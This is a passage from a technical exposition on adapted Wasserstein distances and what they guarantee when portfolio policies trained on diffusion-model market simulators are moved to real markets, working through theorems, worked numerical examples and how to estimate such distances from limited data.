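The portfolio problem of Aghapour and colleagues does not fit the general theorem. Variance is not an expected reward, and the squared gain inside it grows too fast with prices to be Lipschitz. They therefore solve a different problem first. Fix a target gain c and let m(P, c) be the smallest possible expected value of (c − gain)². With risk aversion γ, the best mean-variance value is

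V\*(P) = the largest value over a ≥ 0 of [ 1/(2γ) + a − (γ/2) · m(P, 1/γ + a) ].

The best a is the expected gain of the optimal policy. Since m is an expected loss, we can calculate it by working backwards from the last date, which we can't do directly for the variance.

Their Theorem 4.8 compares this loss under the two laws. If s is today's price, then

|m(P, c) − m(Q, c)| ≤ C₀ · [ (1 + |s| + c) · AW₂ + AW₂² ].

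The proof also works backwards in time, applying the same trade in both markets at each pair of matched histories. Bicausality ensures that when the next prices in the two markets are drawn jointly, each follows its own market's kernel, so the bound for the next date applies from there on. This step needs no averaging because the trade is the same in both markets.

The assumptions are a known starting price, a zero interest rate, a position limit K, and a finite moment of order 2T for the price path, where T is the number of prices. A further condition prevents price changes from being almost perfectly predictable and, together with the convex set of allowed positions, ensures that an optimal strategy exists.

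Corollary 4.9 brings the result back to the original problem. Bounded positions limit the expected gain, so only a bounded range of targets matters. If AW₂ is below 1,

|V\*(P) − V\*(Q)| ≤ C₂ · AW₂(P, Q),

where C₂ depends on γ, T, K and the size of that moment under the real law.

A simulator may generate log prices instead of prices, and exponentiating them magnifies large errors. By Lemma 4.12 of Aghapour and colleagues, if the average of exp(b · |log price|) is bounded for some b greater than 2, the distance between the price laws is at most a constant times the log-price distance raised to the power (b − 2)/b. Ignoring the constant, a log-price distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.1 on the price distance when b = 4 and about 0.015 when b = 24.

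### Keeping the policy that was trained

As with the swapped funds of the first section, a trained policy can do badly in the real environment even though the optimal values are close. This can happen even if the simulator is very accurate. Suppose the real price first falls by 0.001 and then rises by 1, while the simulated price rises by 0.001 and then by 1. The two laws are almost identical, even in AW, and so are the optimal values. The rule "buy one share after a rise, sell one short after a fall" is optimal in the simulator, where the price never falls first. The real price does fall first, so the rule sells short and loses 1 instead of earning 1.

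The rule fails because a difference of 0.002 in the observed price reverses the position. Aghapour and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring a Lipschitz policy. If two price histories and the investor's gains so far are close, then her positions must be close as well, with constant L. Their Lemma 4.10 states that for such a policy

|V(P, φ) − V(Q, φ)| ≤ C₁ · W₂(P, Q),

provided that the moment of order 2T is finite under both laws.

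The distance here is the ordinary Wasserstein distance. The policy already looks only at the past and produces a definite gain on any price path, so we can pair the paths using any coupling and compare the gains. A proof of value stability by averaging must build a new policy from the coupling, and if the coupling uses the future, the new policy will use it too.

The leaky market is consistent with the lemma because the trained policy's Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to n while W₂ shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the false signals get fainter.

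Corollary 4.11 combines the two results. If training has brought φ within ε of the best simulated value, then

V(P, φ) ≥ V(Q, φ) − C₁ · W₂(P, Q)

≥ V\*(Q) − ε − C₁ · W₂(P, Q)

≥ V\*(P) − ε − C₁ · W₂(P, Q) − C₂ · AW₂(P, Q)

≥ V\*(P) − ε − (C₁ + C₂) · AW₂(P, Q).

These are the three comparisons from the first section, and the first line alone is the floor described there. AW₂ is needed only for the third line, which compares the best simulated value with the best real one. The last line holds because W₂ never exceeds AW₂.

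### What steepness costs

The Lipschitz condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the autoregressive example shows. The best policy there, −sign(X₁), jumps from 1 to −1 at zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and Corollary 4.11 does not apply. Yet the policy is optimal under both laws, so it loses no reward in the transfer.

The jump does no harm because the first value has the same law in both processes. The coupling can match every first value with itself, so the policy takes the same position on both paths. Only the second value differs, which lowers the reward by at most 0.040 on average for any policy. A Lipschitz constant is needed when the matched histories differ, as they soon do over longer horizons.

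Someone who knows only W₂ cannot use this shortcut. The formula for W₂ between Gaussian laws gives 0.037 here. For a policy with Lipschitz constant L and positions between −1 and 1, a short calculation gives

C₁ = 1.14 · L + 1.41.

The 1.14 is the root-mean-square change from the first simulated value to the second, so we can compute it without knowing the real environment. The 1.41 is the √2 from before. If a ramp replaces the jump, the position is −L · X₁, cut off at −1 and 1.

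| Lipschitz constant | Value in simulator | Guaranteed real value | Actual real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.341 |
| 1.5 | 0.408 | 0.292 | 0.371 |
| 10 | 0.438 | −0.038 | 0.398 |
| none (jump) | 0.439 | no guarantee | 0.399 |

The steep ramp earns almost as much as the jump, but its guarantee is vacuous, since an investor who does nothing earns zero. The best guarantee comes from a constant of about 1.5. That policy earns 0.028 less than the optimum in the real environment, but its guaranteed minimum rises to 0.292. Whoever trains the policy can make this choice before deployment, because the simulated values and C₁ are both computable.

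### How the constants grow

For expected gain with a position limit, the constant for AW₁ stays at 2K as the horizon grows. The fixed-policy constant of Aghapour and colleagues can grow exponentially with the horizon, because their policies may react to the investor's own gains. Suppose her gains on two matched paths differ by d before a trade. That difference can move her positions apart by up to L · d. After a price change of size z, the gap in gains can reach (1 + L · z) · d, not counting the effect of the price difference between the paths.

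Over eleven trades, this multiplies an early gap by up to 2.9 when L · z = 0.1, 86 when L · z = 0.5, and 2,048 when L · z = 1. In the proof, the sensitivity of the final gain to the price path grows like the size of the path raised to the power T − 1, so the lemma needs such high moments.

A policy that depends only on prices, not on past gains, avoids this compounding. Its positions on two matched paths differ by at most L times the distance between the price histories, so the gaps add up from trade to trade instead of multiplying. Ignoring past gains is a drawback in mean-variance investing, where the best trade usually depends on how far the investor is from her target.

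These are worst-case factors, and real gaps often cancel. A certificate, however, can only use cancellation that someone has proved.

The moments are harder to deal with than the horizon. An investor chooses K and γ, and she can estimate the simulator's moments from fresh samples, but the moment under P depends on a law she doesn't know. With twelve prices, this moment is of order 24. Even for a single standard normal variable, the 24th moment comes mostly from values around 4.9 standard deviations from the mean. Values at least that extreme occur about once in a million draws, so a few hundred observations give almost no information about the moment. If prices have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of a large move falls only as a power of its size, the moment may be infinite. The bound on this moment is therefore an assumption about the market that a sceptic could reasonably dispute.

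The distance can also grow with the horizon. To bound it, Pflug and Pichler (2026) multiply each step's kernel error by an expansion factor for every later step, then add up the results. With a kernel error of 0.01 in each of twelve months and no expansion, the bound is 0.12. An expansion factor of 1.1 a month raises it to 0.21, and 1.5 raises it to 2.57.

Their kernel error is the largest error over all histories. In the autoregressive example it is infinite, because the error, 0.05 · |x|, is unbounded, even though AW₂ is only 0.05. Pflug and Pichler do not turn their distance bounds into explicit bounds on optimal values and policies, but leave this as a next step.

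### The Lipschitz constant of a neural policy

Unlike the real moments, a network's Lipschitz constant depends only on its weights, which its developer can inspect. A standard network alternates linear layers with simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases the difference between two inputs. Each linear layer multiplies differences by at most a factor that is easy to calculate. The product of these factors is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

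Multiplying the layers' stretch factors often gives a loose upper bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant. Three layers with factors of 4 give 64, and six give 4,096, but the true constant is usually smaller because the input difference that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Measuring how sharply the policy reacts at many sampled inputs usually gives a smaller number, but a certificate cannot rely on it. It is only a lower bound on the constant, since the policy may react more sharply between the samples.

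In the pipeline of Aghapour and colleagues, a recurrent network compresses the price history into a fixed set of numbers, which the policy takes as input. The relevant constant is that of the whole map from prices to position, so it depends on the recurrent network as well as the policy. If that network magnifies differences in its memory by a factor of 1.2 each month, a difference in the first month can grow by a factor of about 9 over twelve months.

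A more promising approach is to limit the constant during training by rescaling any layer whose factor exceeds a chosen value. This guarantees the limit, and the drop in the simulated score shows how much the limit reduces performance. No single limit suits every problem, because the constant has units, such as shares per dollar, and only its product with the size of price changes and the distance matters.

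In the autoregressive example, a network with a certified constant of 64 has a C₁ of about 74. W₂ would have to fall from 0.037 to about 0.003 to guarantee that the network's value in the real environment is at least 0.2, which is less than half its value in the simulator.

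## Building a simulator with a proved error bound

The bounds in the previous section are useful only if the distance between the simulator and reality is small. Aghapour and colleagues proved that the adapted distance between their month-by-month sampler and the real process goes to zero as the training error shrinks and the numerical settings improve. But their bound is too large to use for a twelve-month problem, mainly because of how the proof carries errors from one month to the next.

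### Whole paths and single months

The simplest way to generate a year of returns on ten assets is to treat the year as a list of 120 numbers and train a diffusion model on such lists, as one would on images. The known guarantees for this approach, which Aghapour and colleagues review, limit W, total variation or KL. A limit on W isn't enough, since the leaky simulator has a small W and a large AW. A limit on total variation does help when the paths are bounded. For paths inside a ball of radius 1, *Time-Causal VAE* uses the inequality

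AW₁ ≤ 2 · (2ᵀ − 1) · total variation.

At T = 12, the multiplier is 8,190. The total variation guarantees also require the paths to have a probability density, so they don't cover the market in which ten assets share three shocks a month.

*Diffusion Models for Adaptive Sequential Data Generation* (2026) raises another objection, that denoising a whole path at once lets later months influence earlier ones. This does happen during generation, but AW depends only on the law of the finished paths. If that law is exactly right, so are its kernels, whatever order the numbers were generated in. Drawing one month at a time doesn't prevent leaks either. We could generate the leaky simulator's paths that way, by drawing 1.1, 1.0 or 0.9 first and then a final price from the matching row of its table.

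The advantage of working month by month is that training fits the kernel after each history in the data. The leaky simulator's wrong odds after an unchanged price barely affect W₂, but this kind of training would penalize them on every real path.

A sequential model also lets a trainer start from the last twelve real months and draw as many continuations as she likes.

### How the sampler works

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage to the data. Take one standardised return x and a noising time τ, and form

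noisy value = e^(−τ) · x + √(1 − e^(−2τ)) · z,

where z is standard normal noise. At τ = 0.01 the noisy value keeps 99% of x and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. At τ = 1 it keeps 37%, and at τ = 5 less than 1%, so almost nothing but noise remains.

To generate a return, the sampler starts with pure noise and runs this process backwards in small steps. Each step requires the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the noisy values' density. Given the history of earlier months, the score equals

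( e^(−τ) · best guess of x − noisy value ) / (1 − e^(−2τ)),

where the best guess is the expected value of x given the noisy value and the history. Learning the score therefore amounts to learning to guess next month's return from a blurred copy of it and the months before. During training, the computer adds known noise to a recorded return, and the network has to estimate that noise from the noisy value and the history.

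The formula becomes unstable as τ approaches zero because its denominator vanishes. For a return that the history determines completely, the slope of the score is about −50 at τ = 0.01 and −5,000 at τ = 0.0001. Markets with few shocks have many combinations of assets with such returns. Aghapour and colleagues therefore stop the backward process at a small time τ₀. This leaves a little noise in each generated return, and so in the history that the sampler feeds back to itself. In their analysis, they add the same amount of noise to the real histories so that the network trains on the kind of history it will later receive.

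The full procedure is then a loop:

1. Draw the first month by running the backward process from pure noise, with no history.
2. Append the result to the history.
3. Draw fresh noise and run the backward process again, using the score for that history.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path has T months.

The theorem describes an idealised version of this loop, in which the backward process runs in continuous time and the network takes the whole noisy history as input. The portfolio program takes 500 discrete steps per month with an extra correction after each, and a recurrent network summarises the last twelve months without added noise. The program also discards any path that contains an infinite value or a loss of 100% or more, and draws another. The theorem does not cover the discretisation or the discarding. Aghapour and colleagues count any information the recurrent network loses as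 part of the score error.

### What the theorem states

Theorem 3.2 of Aghapour and colleagues uses four quantities besides the horizon:

- εₛ is the score error, a limit on the root-mean-square difference between the network's score and the true one. It must hold in every month and at every noising time from τ₀ upwards, averaged over noisy real histories.
- S is the total noising time.
- τ₀ is the time at which the backward process stops.
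- D describes how far out the network lets values drift before it pulls them back towards zero.

With a = 2^−(T−1), the theorem states that

AW₂² ≤ Gᵀ · τ₀ + C · T² · D² · S · [ (D · e^(−S))^a + e^(−c · a · √D) + S^(a/2) · (D · εₛ)^a ].

The first term is the error from stopping early. Inside the brackets, the first item arises because the sampler starts from pure noise, whereas real data noised for a time S still contain a trace of the original. The second accounts for rare extreme values, and the third for the score error. The theorem gives no numerical values for the constants G, C and c. C depends on τ₀ and can grow as τ₀ shrinks, so stopping later lowers the first term but may raise the rest.

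The assumptions about the real process are these:

- The tails are light: for some b > 0, the average of exp(b · |value|) is finite. This excludes power-law tails.
- Similar histories have similar kernels, so the W₂ distance between two kernels is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their histories. A currency peg that breaks once reserves fall below a threshold would violate this.
- The true scores change gradually with the noisy value and the history, and grow at most linearly.

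No density is necessary, so the market with three shocks is allowed. Aghapour and colleagues show that jointly normal processes and processes with finitely many paths satisfy the conditions on the scores.

The network's score must also change gradually with the history. In the leaky example, if the real price is always 1 after the first month, the data contain no examples of what follows 1.1. A sampler that makes a small first-month error and generates 1.1 then uses a kernel that was not tested on any training example. The proof can extend accuracy from real histories to generated ones only if the network gives similar scores for nearby histories.

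Aghapour and colleagues prove that suitable networks exist for any target score error, with D growing roughly like T times the square of log(1/εₛ). They don't prove that training will find such a network.

### Twelve months of square roots

The exponent a halves with every extra month. The table shows a score error of one in a million raised to the power a, leaving out D and the other constants.

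| Horizon T | Exponent a | Factor from εₛ = 10⁻⁶ | εₛ needed for a factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.032 | 0.0001 |
| 6 | 1/32 | 0.65 | 10⁻³² |
| 12 | 1/2048 | 0.993 | 10⁻²⁰⁴⁸ |

A better network lowers the bound noticeably at T = 3 but makes almost no difference at T = 12. The error in the last row is far smaller than the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can store, about 10⁻³²⁴.

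The noise at the start causes the same problem. On the theorem's scale, the portfolio program's noising schedule amounts to S of about 5. At T = 12, e^(−5) to the power 1/2048 is 0.998. The theorem requires C and D to exceed 1, so this item alone contributes more than 144 × 5 × 0.998 ≈ 718 to the bound on AW₂². If the returns and their simulated counterparts all have mean 0 and variance 1, pairing real and simulated paths at random gives a bicausal coupling with an average squared difference of 2 for each of the 120 numbers, or 240 in total. The theorem's bound is therefore vacuous here, because it is larger than the one we get without training anything. Noising for longer would eventually help, but S would have to reach about 19,000 before this item fell below 240.

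To see where the exponent comes from, let Aₜ be the average squared gap between the real and generated histories after t months. The proof limits the total variation between the two kernels for the next month, and this limit grows in proportion to the gap between the histories, √Aₜ. It then turns total variation into a squared distance. Leaving the starting noise and the tails aside, the result is

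Aₜ₊₁ ≤ Aₜ + C · √Aₜ + C · εₛ.

With C = 1 and εₛ = 10⁻⁶, the limit on A is 10⁻⁶ after the first month, 0.001 after the second, 0.03 after the third and 0.2 after the fourth. By the twelfth it is about 15.

Aghapour and colleagues attribute this to their proof strategy and describe it as a worst case under general assumptions. They have no direct proof that the learned kernels change gradually in W₂ as the history changes. If such a proof gave Aₜ₊₁ ≤ 2Aₜ + 10⁻⁶, the bound would still grow exponentially, but would be only 0.004 after twelve months.

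### When errors add up instead

Proposition 3.4 of Aghapour and colleagues removes the exponent under stronger conditions. Both the real and the learned kernels must be Markov, so that only the latest value matters, and contractive: the W₂ distance between the kernels after two values must be at most κ times the distance between the values, with κ below 1. Then

AW₂² ≤ C · T · (τ₀ + Δ),

where Δ is the average squared error of a single kernel in the worst month, plus the error in the first month. For a fixed Δ the bound grows in proportion to T.

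For example, suppose κ = 0.5 and each learned kernel has an error of 0.01. Each month, the existing gap halves and the kernel error adds at most 0.01, so the gap never exceeds 0.02. Over twelve months, AW₂² is at most 12 × 0.02² = 0.0048, so AW₂ is at most 0.07.

A random walk narrowly fails the condition. Its next value is the current one plus independent noise, so a gap of 0.01 this month is still 0.01 next month and κ = 1. Because earlier errors don't shrink as new ones are added, the gap grows by 0.01 a month, and the bound on AW₂ after twelve months is 0.25. Log prices often look like a random walk, but their returns may be contractive. A modeller could apply the proposition to the returns and then sum them to get log prices. Summing multiplies AW₂ by at most about 8 over twelve months.

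The Markov condition is harder to meet. If a turbulent month tends to follow several turbulent ones, the latest return alone doesn't determine the kernel. The portfolio program also conditions on twelve months, so its learned kernels are not Markov in the latest return. A developer could in principle check contraction for the learned kernels, but would have to assume it for the real ones.

The difficulty disappears if the model generates only one period. Aghapour and colleagues mention a 2025 diffusion model by Chen and colleagues for returns that a few common factors drive. It treats the returns as static data and comes with a guarantee in total variation. Since the model never conditions on its own output, errors have no generated history to build up in. The adaptive sampler has a similar guarantee when each month's history comes from real data. The average squared W₂ error of a kernel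 is then at most

C · [ D · (√S · εₛ + e^(−S)) + e^(−c · √D) ],

so a score error of one in a million enters as one in a million. That is enough for an investor who looks one month ahead and starts afresh each month. It doesn't cover a policy that plans over the year on generated paths.

### Keeping two paths together

*Diffusion Models for Adaptive Sequential Data Generation* also proposes a sampler that draws each value by a separate backward diffusion, given the values before it. Its guarantee limits total variation instead of AW, and the errors add up over the horizon. For each step, Theorem 4.12 limits the average total variation between the real and learned kernels by a constant times

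√τ₀ · (log(1/τ₀))^(d/2) + e^(−S) + √(S · score error) + u(d).

Here the score error is a mean square averaged over noising times. The number d is the length of the network's window, including the value it predicts, and u(d) is the error from ignoring everything older. The total variation distance between the distributions of whole paths is at most the sum of these one-step errors.

The theorem assumes that the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, that the conditional densities are smooth, and that the distant past matters little. It does not cover the market with three shocks, which has no conditional densities.

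A further result replaces the assumption of a small score error with a bound based on the number of training paths, n, and requires those paths to be independent. If the densities have smoothness β, the one-step error shrinks like n^(−β/(4(d+β))), apart from u(d) and a power of log n. With β = 2, one past value in the window and n = 1,000, this expression equals 0.42. The power of log n is then more than 90 million, while total variation never exceeds 1, so the result shows how fast the error shrinks as n grows but gives no usable number.

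The additive structure is still valuable, because the same idea leads to a bound on AW. Draw the real and simulated paths together and keep them identical for as long as possible, giving both the same next value wherever their kernels overlap. Each draw uses only the past, so the coupling is bicausal. The chance that the paths separate in a given month is at most the average total variation between the two kernels after a real history. If the squared gap between two paths can never exceed B, then

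AW₂² ≤ B · (sum of the average one-step total variations).

This argument also avoids the exponent 2^−(T−1). The estimates in Aghapour and colleagues' proof imply that the average one-step total variation after a shared history is at most a constant times e^(−S) + √S · εₛ. With S = 20, εₛ = 10⁻⁶ and the constant set to 1, the chance that the paths separate within twelve months is about 0.00005. Because their paths are unbounded, a tail bound has to replace B, and their proof already contains such a bound for each law. The result still includes the early-stopping term and the unknown constants.

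The coupling also improves the inequality for whole paths. The average one-step total variation in any month is at most the total variation between paths through that month plus the total variation between paths through the previous month. Summing these bounds over all months replaces 2ᵀ − 1 with 2T − 1, which reduces the multiplier from 8,190 to 46.

### What the training loss hides

Even a sharp theorem needs a value for εₛ, and the training loss doesn't provide one. The network can't compare its output with the true score, which nobody knows, so it learns from the noise that the computer added. Aghapour and colleagues prove that minimizing this denoising loss is equivalent to minimizing the score error, because

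denoising loss = score error + a constant that does not depend on the network.

The score error in this equation is a mean square, so εₛ² must be at least as large as this error. The constant measures how much of the noise even a perfect network would fail to identify. It depends on how predictable the data are, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

A network can have the same loss in two markets but a different score error in each. Suppose the monthly return is normal with variance 1 in both markets. In the first, past returns don't help predict the next one. In the second, last month's return explains a quarter of the variance. Signal and noise have equal weight at a noising time of about 0.35. At that time, a network that ignores the history and uses −x as the score of a noisy value x has a loss, the average squared error in estimating the noise, of 0.50 in both markets, however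 much data we use to measure it. The network is perfect in the first market. In the second, a perfect network would reach 0.43, and this network's score error corresponds to an εₛ of at least 0.38.

Training a second network can expose a fault in the first. If the second network reaches a loss of 0.45, at least 0.05 of the first network's loss is avoidable. But failing to find a better network doesn't prove that none exists.

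The constant cannot be negative, so the loss is an upper limit on the score error, but this limit is too loose to be useful at short noising times. At τ = 0.01 in the unpredictable market, the constant is 49.5 in the theorem's units, so even for a perfect network the limit on εₛ is about 7. Aghapour and colleagues could measure the score error directly only in a synthetic experiment, where they had specified the data-generating process.

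*Time-Causal VAE* has a bound whose terms look easier to measure. The network's encoder turns each real path into a noisy code, and its decoder rebuilds the path from the code. To generate a new path, the decoder takes a code drawn from a separate distribution, the prior. If the decoder's paths stay inside a ball of radius 1, then

causal distance ≤ reconstruction error + 2 · (2ᵀ − 1) · √(KL/2),

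where KL compares the distribution of the real paths' codes with the prior. The distance is the one-sided kind that requires causality from reality to the simulator, so it does detect the leaky market.

The proof uses 2 as the maximum distance between two paths in the ball, so the bound is informative only if it is below 2. At T = 12, that requires a KL divergence below about 0.0000001, or below 0.004 with the smaller multiplier of 46. Some tests in *Time-Causal VAE* used 60-month paths, for which the published multiplier is about 2 × 10¹⁸.

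The reconstruction error is an average that anyone can estimate on fresh data. The KL term is harder to estimate because the distribution of the codes has no convenient formula. Training therefore uses a larger quantity, the latent loss, which equals the KL plus the information that the codes carry about the paths. That information can't be close to zero in a useful model, because the decoder can't rebuild the path without it. One nat (the unit of information here) is enough to narrow the uncertainty about a single normally distributed number to 37% of its original standard deviation, and a twelve-month path contains at least twelve numbers. Yet a latent loss of 1 makes the second term 46 × 0.71 ≈ 33, even with the smaller multiplier.

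## Estimating the distance from limited real data

The training loss can't reveal how far a simulator is from the real process, so a developer has to compare the simulator with real paths. AW obeys the triangle inequality. For any model P̂ built from the recorded paths,

AW(P, Q) ≤ AW(P, P̂) + AW(P̂, Q).

The developer knows both laws in the last term and can bound the distance between them. The other term, AW(P, P̂), is the estimation error. A certificate needs an upper confidence limit on this error, a number that the error exceeds in at most, say, 5% of samples. Since Q doesn't appear in this term, such a limit would hold for every simulator at once, even one trained on the same paths. However, the inequality is loose when the simulator is more accurate than P̂. For a perfect simulator, the right-hand side is twice the estimation error, although the true distance is zero.

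### Why the raw paths fail

The obvious choice for P̂ is the empirical measure, which gives each of the N recorded paths probability 1/N. As N grows, it generally does not converge to the real law in AW, although it does in ordinary Wasserstein distance.

If prices are continuous, no two recorded paths have the same price after the first month, so anyone who uses the sample as a model can identify a path from that price and look up the rest. *Fundamental Properties of Process Distances* (2017) compares such a sample to a fan, whose branches separate at the first step and never split again.

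Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance*, illustrate the damage with a stopping problem. In terms of prices, suppose a share costs 100 today and its price changes each month by an independent normal amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A buyer must buy one share now, after one month or after two. In reality, no timing rule gives an average price below 100. If the buyer treats the raw sample as the model, the first month's price reveals the second month's, so she waits a month and then pays the lower of the two. Her average price in the model is about 99.60, and a larger sample doesn't correct this error.

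AW₁ between the sample and the truth stays above 0.79 here. After one month, the real forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but the raw sample's forecast is a single point, which makes the sample an extreme version of the leaky simulator. The average distance between the two forecasts is at least 0.798.

### Grouping similar histories

Backhoff and colleagues repair the sample by rounding it. They assume all values lie between 0 and 1, divide that range into cells, and move every observation to the centre of its cell. Paths that pass through the same cells then share a history, and their different continuations form a kernel.

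With one asset, two months and 1,000 paths, the recipe uses ten cells of width 0.1, each holding 100 paths on average. Narrower cells would reduce the rounding error but increase the sampling error, because each cell would hold fewer continuations. With ten cells the two errors are about equal, since the cell width is 0.1 and the sampling error from 100 paths is about 1/√100 = 0.1.

The distance from this "adapted empirical measure" to the real law goes to zero as N grows, for every law on the bounded range. To say how fast, Backhoff and colleagues assume that the real kernels are Lipschitz. If each month consists of d numbers, the average AW₁ error is then at most a constant C times

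- N^(−1/(T+1)) for d = 1,
- N^(−1/(2T)) · log(N + 1) for d = 2,
- N^(−1/(dT)) for d ≥ 3.

The table leaves out the constant.

| Assets d | Months T | Factor with 860 paths | Paths needed for a factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 10³ |
| 1 | 12 | 0.595 | 10¹³ |
| 10 | 2 | 0.713 | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 12 | 0.945 | 10¹²⁰ |

The factor N^(−1/(dT)) equals 1 for a single path. With ten assets and twelve months, 860 paths therefore improve the bound by about 5%, and halving the single-path bound would take 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, paths. The improvement is small because the recipe calls for only 860^(1/12) ≈ 1.8 cells a month for all ten returns together, while labelling each return "high" or "low" would already create 1,024 cells, more than there are paths. The raw sample's error in ordinary Wasserstein distance shrinks at the same rate, which is sharp for general laws, so bicausality doesn't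 cause the slow convergence.

If the real process is Markov, two paths need to share only their current cell, not their whole history. A modified estimator then converges at the two-month rate at every horizon, and the factor for ten assets over twelve months falls from 0.945 to 0.713.

Data alone can't establish the Markov property, though. It requires that older returns add nothing to the forecast once we know the latest one, which is a form of conditional independence. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every continuous distribution, it also detects any given violation at most 5% of the time. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) restates this theorem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains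 that testing fails because continuous values never repeat. We therefore never see two months with exactly the same current return but different pasts. Testing becomes possible if we assume that nearly equal returns have similar consequences, which is again a smoothness assumption.

### From a rate to a confidence limit

Backhoff and colleagues also bound the chance of an unlucky sample:

probability that AW₁ ≥ C · rate + ε is at most 2T · exp(−c · N · ε²).

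For twelve months, 860 paths and a 5% chance of error, this gives ε = 0.085 if c = 1. This allowance for an unrepresentative sample adds little to the bound, which comes almost entirely from C times the rate. Both c and C depend on the Lipschitz constant of the real kernels.

For one asset and two months, we can follow the proof with explicit numbers. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the real kernel, 1,000 paths and ten cells give an average AW₁ error of at most

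0.166 + 0.116 · L.

With L = 1 this is 0.28, which might be small enough to use. With L = 10 it is 1.32, which is large given that two processes on this range can be at most 2 apart. So the method gives a confidence limit on the unsmoothed distance, but only if we can supply L and the range of possible values. For the ten-industry portfolio, the limit would be useless even with both. That problem also needs AW₂, and if no matched values differ by more than B, we can conclude only that AW₂² ≤ B · AW₁.

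*Incorporating statistical model error into the calculation of acceptability prices* gives an earlier, weaker confidence statement. It replaces the cells with a smooth density fitted to the paths, and shows that the probability of the distance exceeding ε is at most exp(−K · N · ε^(2dT+4)) once the number of paths N is large enough. For ten assets and twelve months (d = 10, T = 12), the exponent of ε is 244. If the unknown constant K were 1, it would take about 10⁷⁴ paths to show with 95% confidence that the distance is at most 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the real density stays above some positive level throughout the range, so that every combination of returns is possible. This assumption fails in a market where three shared shocks drive the returns of all ten assets.

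Real returns have no fixed upper limit. *Convergence of Adapted Empirical Measures on R^d* (Acciaio and Hou, 2023) extends the method to unbounded values, including a version whose cells get wider far from the origin, where data are sparse. The average error converges at the same rates if the tails are light enough. But if only finitely many moments exist, the chance of a large error shrinks like a power of N instead of exponentially, so high confidence requires much more data.

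### Blurring both laws

Adding noise can also make separate paths overlap. To compute the smoothed AW distance, we add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value under both laws, then measure AW between the blurred laws. Larsson, Park and Wiesel (2025) prove in *The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* that the blurred sample approaches the blurred real law at the rate N^(−1/2), whatever the number of assets or months. This works because blurring makes the kernels change gradually with the history, even if the original ones jump.

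The theorem requires the data to have light tails relative to the noise. For AW₂ over twelve months with independent normal returns, the condition as stated holds only if the noise level σ is at least 32 times the standard deviation of the returns. For bounded data, it holds for any σ.

The constant in front of N^(−1/2) also depends on the dimension. Larsson and colleagues note that for AW₁ it grows like σ^(−dT/2) as σ shrinks. With ten assets, twelve months and σ = 0.5, that expression is about 10¹⁸, and N = 860 reduces the bound only by a factor of √860 ≈ 29.

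A more basic problem is that the smoothed distance can be small even when the simulator leaks future information. Suppose the real price change is 0 in the first month and +1 or −1 in the second, with equal chances. In the simulator, the first month's change is +0.01 before a rise and −0.01 before a fall, so it reveals the second month's change. AW₁ is 1.01, but after blurring with σ = 0.1 it is only 0.08, because the noise hides the small difference in the first month. Larsson and colleagues point out that convergence in the smoothed distance is equivalent to convergence in ordinary Wasserstein distance, not in AW. A simulator with a faint enough leak would therefore pass a test based on the smoothed distance.

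If both laws have Lipschitz kernels, the two distances differ by at most a constant times σ. The simulator's kernels in this example have a Lipschitz constant of 100, which its developer could discover, but nobody can look up the Lipschitz constant for the real process.

If the blur σ is reduced as data accumulate, the convergence rate depends on the dimension again. If the sampling error is σ^(−dT/2) · N^(−1/2) and blurring adds an error of σ, the best σ and the resulting total error are both about N^(−1/(dT+2)). *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones* (Acciaio, Hou and Pammer, 2025) cites this rate for laws with Lipschitz kernels. For the portfolio, it gives a factor of 0.946, practically the same as for the grid.

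### A bootstrap limit without unknown constants

Wang (2026), in *Limit distributions and bootstrap for smooth adapted Wasserstein distances*, goes beyond a rate. Multiplied by √N, the distance between the blurred sample and the blurred truth settles into a fixed distribution as N grows. That distribution depends on the unknown real law, but a bootstrap can approximate it:

1. Draw N whole paths from the sample at random, allowing repeats.
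2. Blur the resampled paths and the original sample, and compute AW between them.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

That value is an approximate 95% upper limit on the distance between the blurred sample and the blurred real law, and it becomes exact as N grows. We resample whole paths because drawing each month separately would destroy the dependence between months. The proof covers bounded data with any σ. For AW₂ it also covers normal laws with any σ, which removes the factor of 32. It does not cover heavy-tailed laws.

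Wang tested the method on a put option that the holder can exercise after six or twelve months, in a market with only four possible paths. Wang simulated 600 data sets for each of five sample sizes between 50 and 12,800. The nominal 95% limit on the distance held in 94.2% to 96.3% of the data sets, depending on the sample size.

Wang multiplies the distance by 105, the Lipschitz constant of the payoff, to get a bound on the error in the option's value. At 12,800 paths, the typical AW₂ bound is 0.52, about four times the actual error's 95th percentile of 0.13. At 860 paths, the limiting distribution implies a bound of about 2.0. Blurring also raises the option's value from 7.94 to 8.97. This bias of 1.03 doesn't shrink with more data, and Wang could calculate it only because the true process was an input to the simulation.

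The bootstrap supplies only part of a confidence limit for the unsmoothed distance. The limit also needs the distance between the real law and its blurred version, which has to come from an assumption about the real kernels. The bootstrap is also hard to compute beyond small problems, since every resample requires a new AW distance between two blurred laws.

Wang observes that the blurred model gives the true value of the problem if the decision-maker sees only noisy values and receives a payoff based on them. An investor could create part of this situation by adding noise to her policy's inputs. The market would still pay her according to the real prices, but if her reward has Lipschitz constant L in the prices, using real instead of noisy prices changes her average reward by at most L times the average size of the noise. This approach requires no assumption about the real kernels, but it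 doesn't allow her to compare her policy with those that react to differences smaller than the noise.

### Using the smoothness of the density

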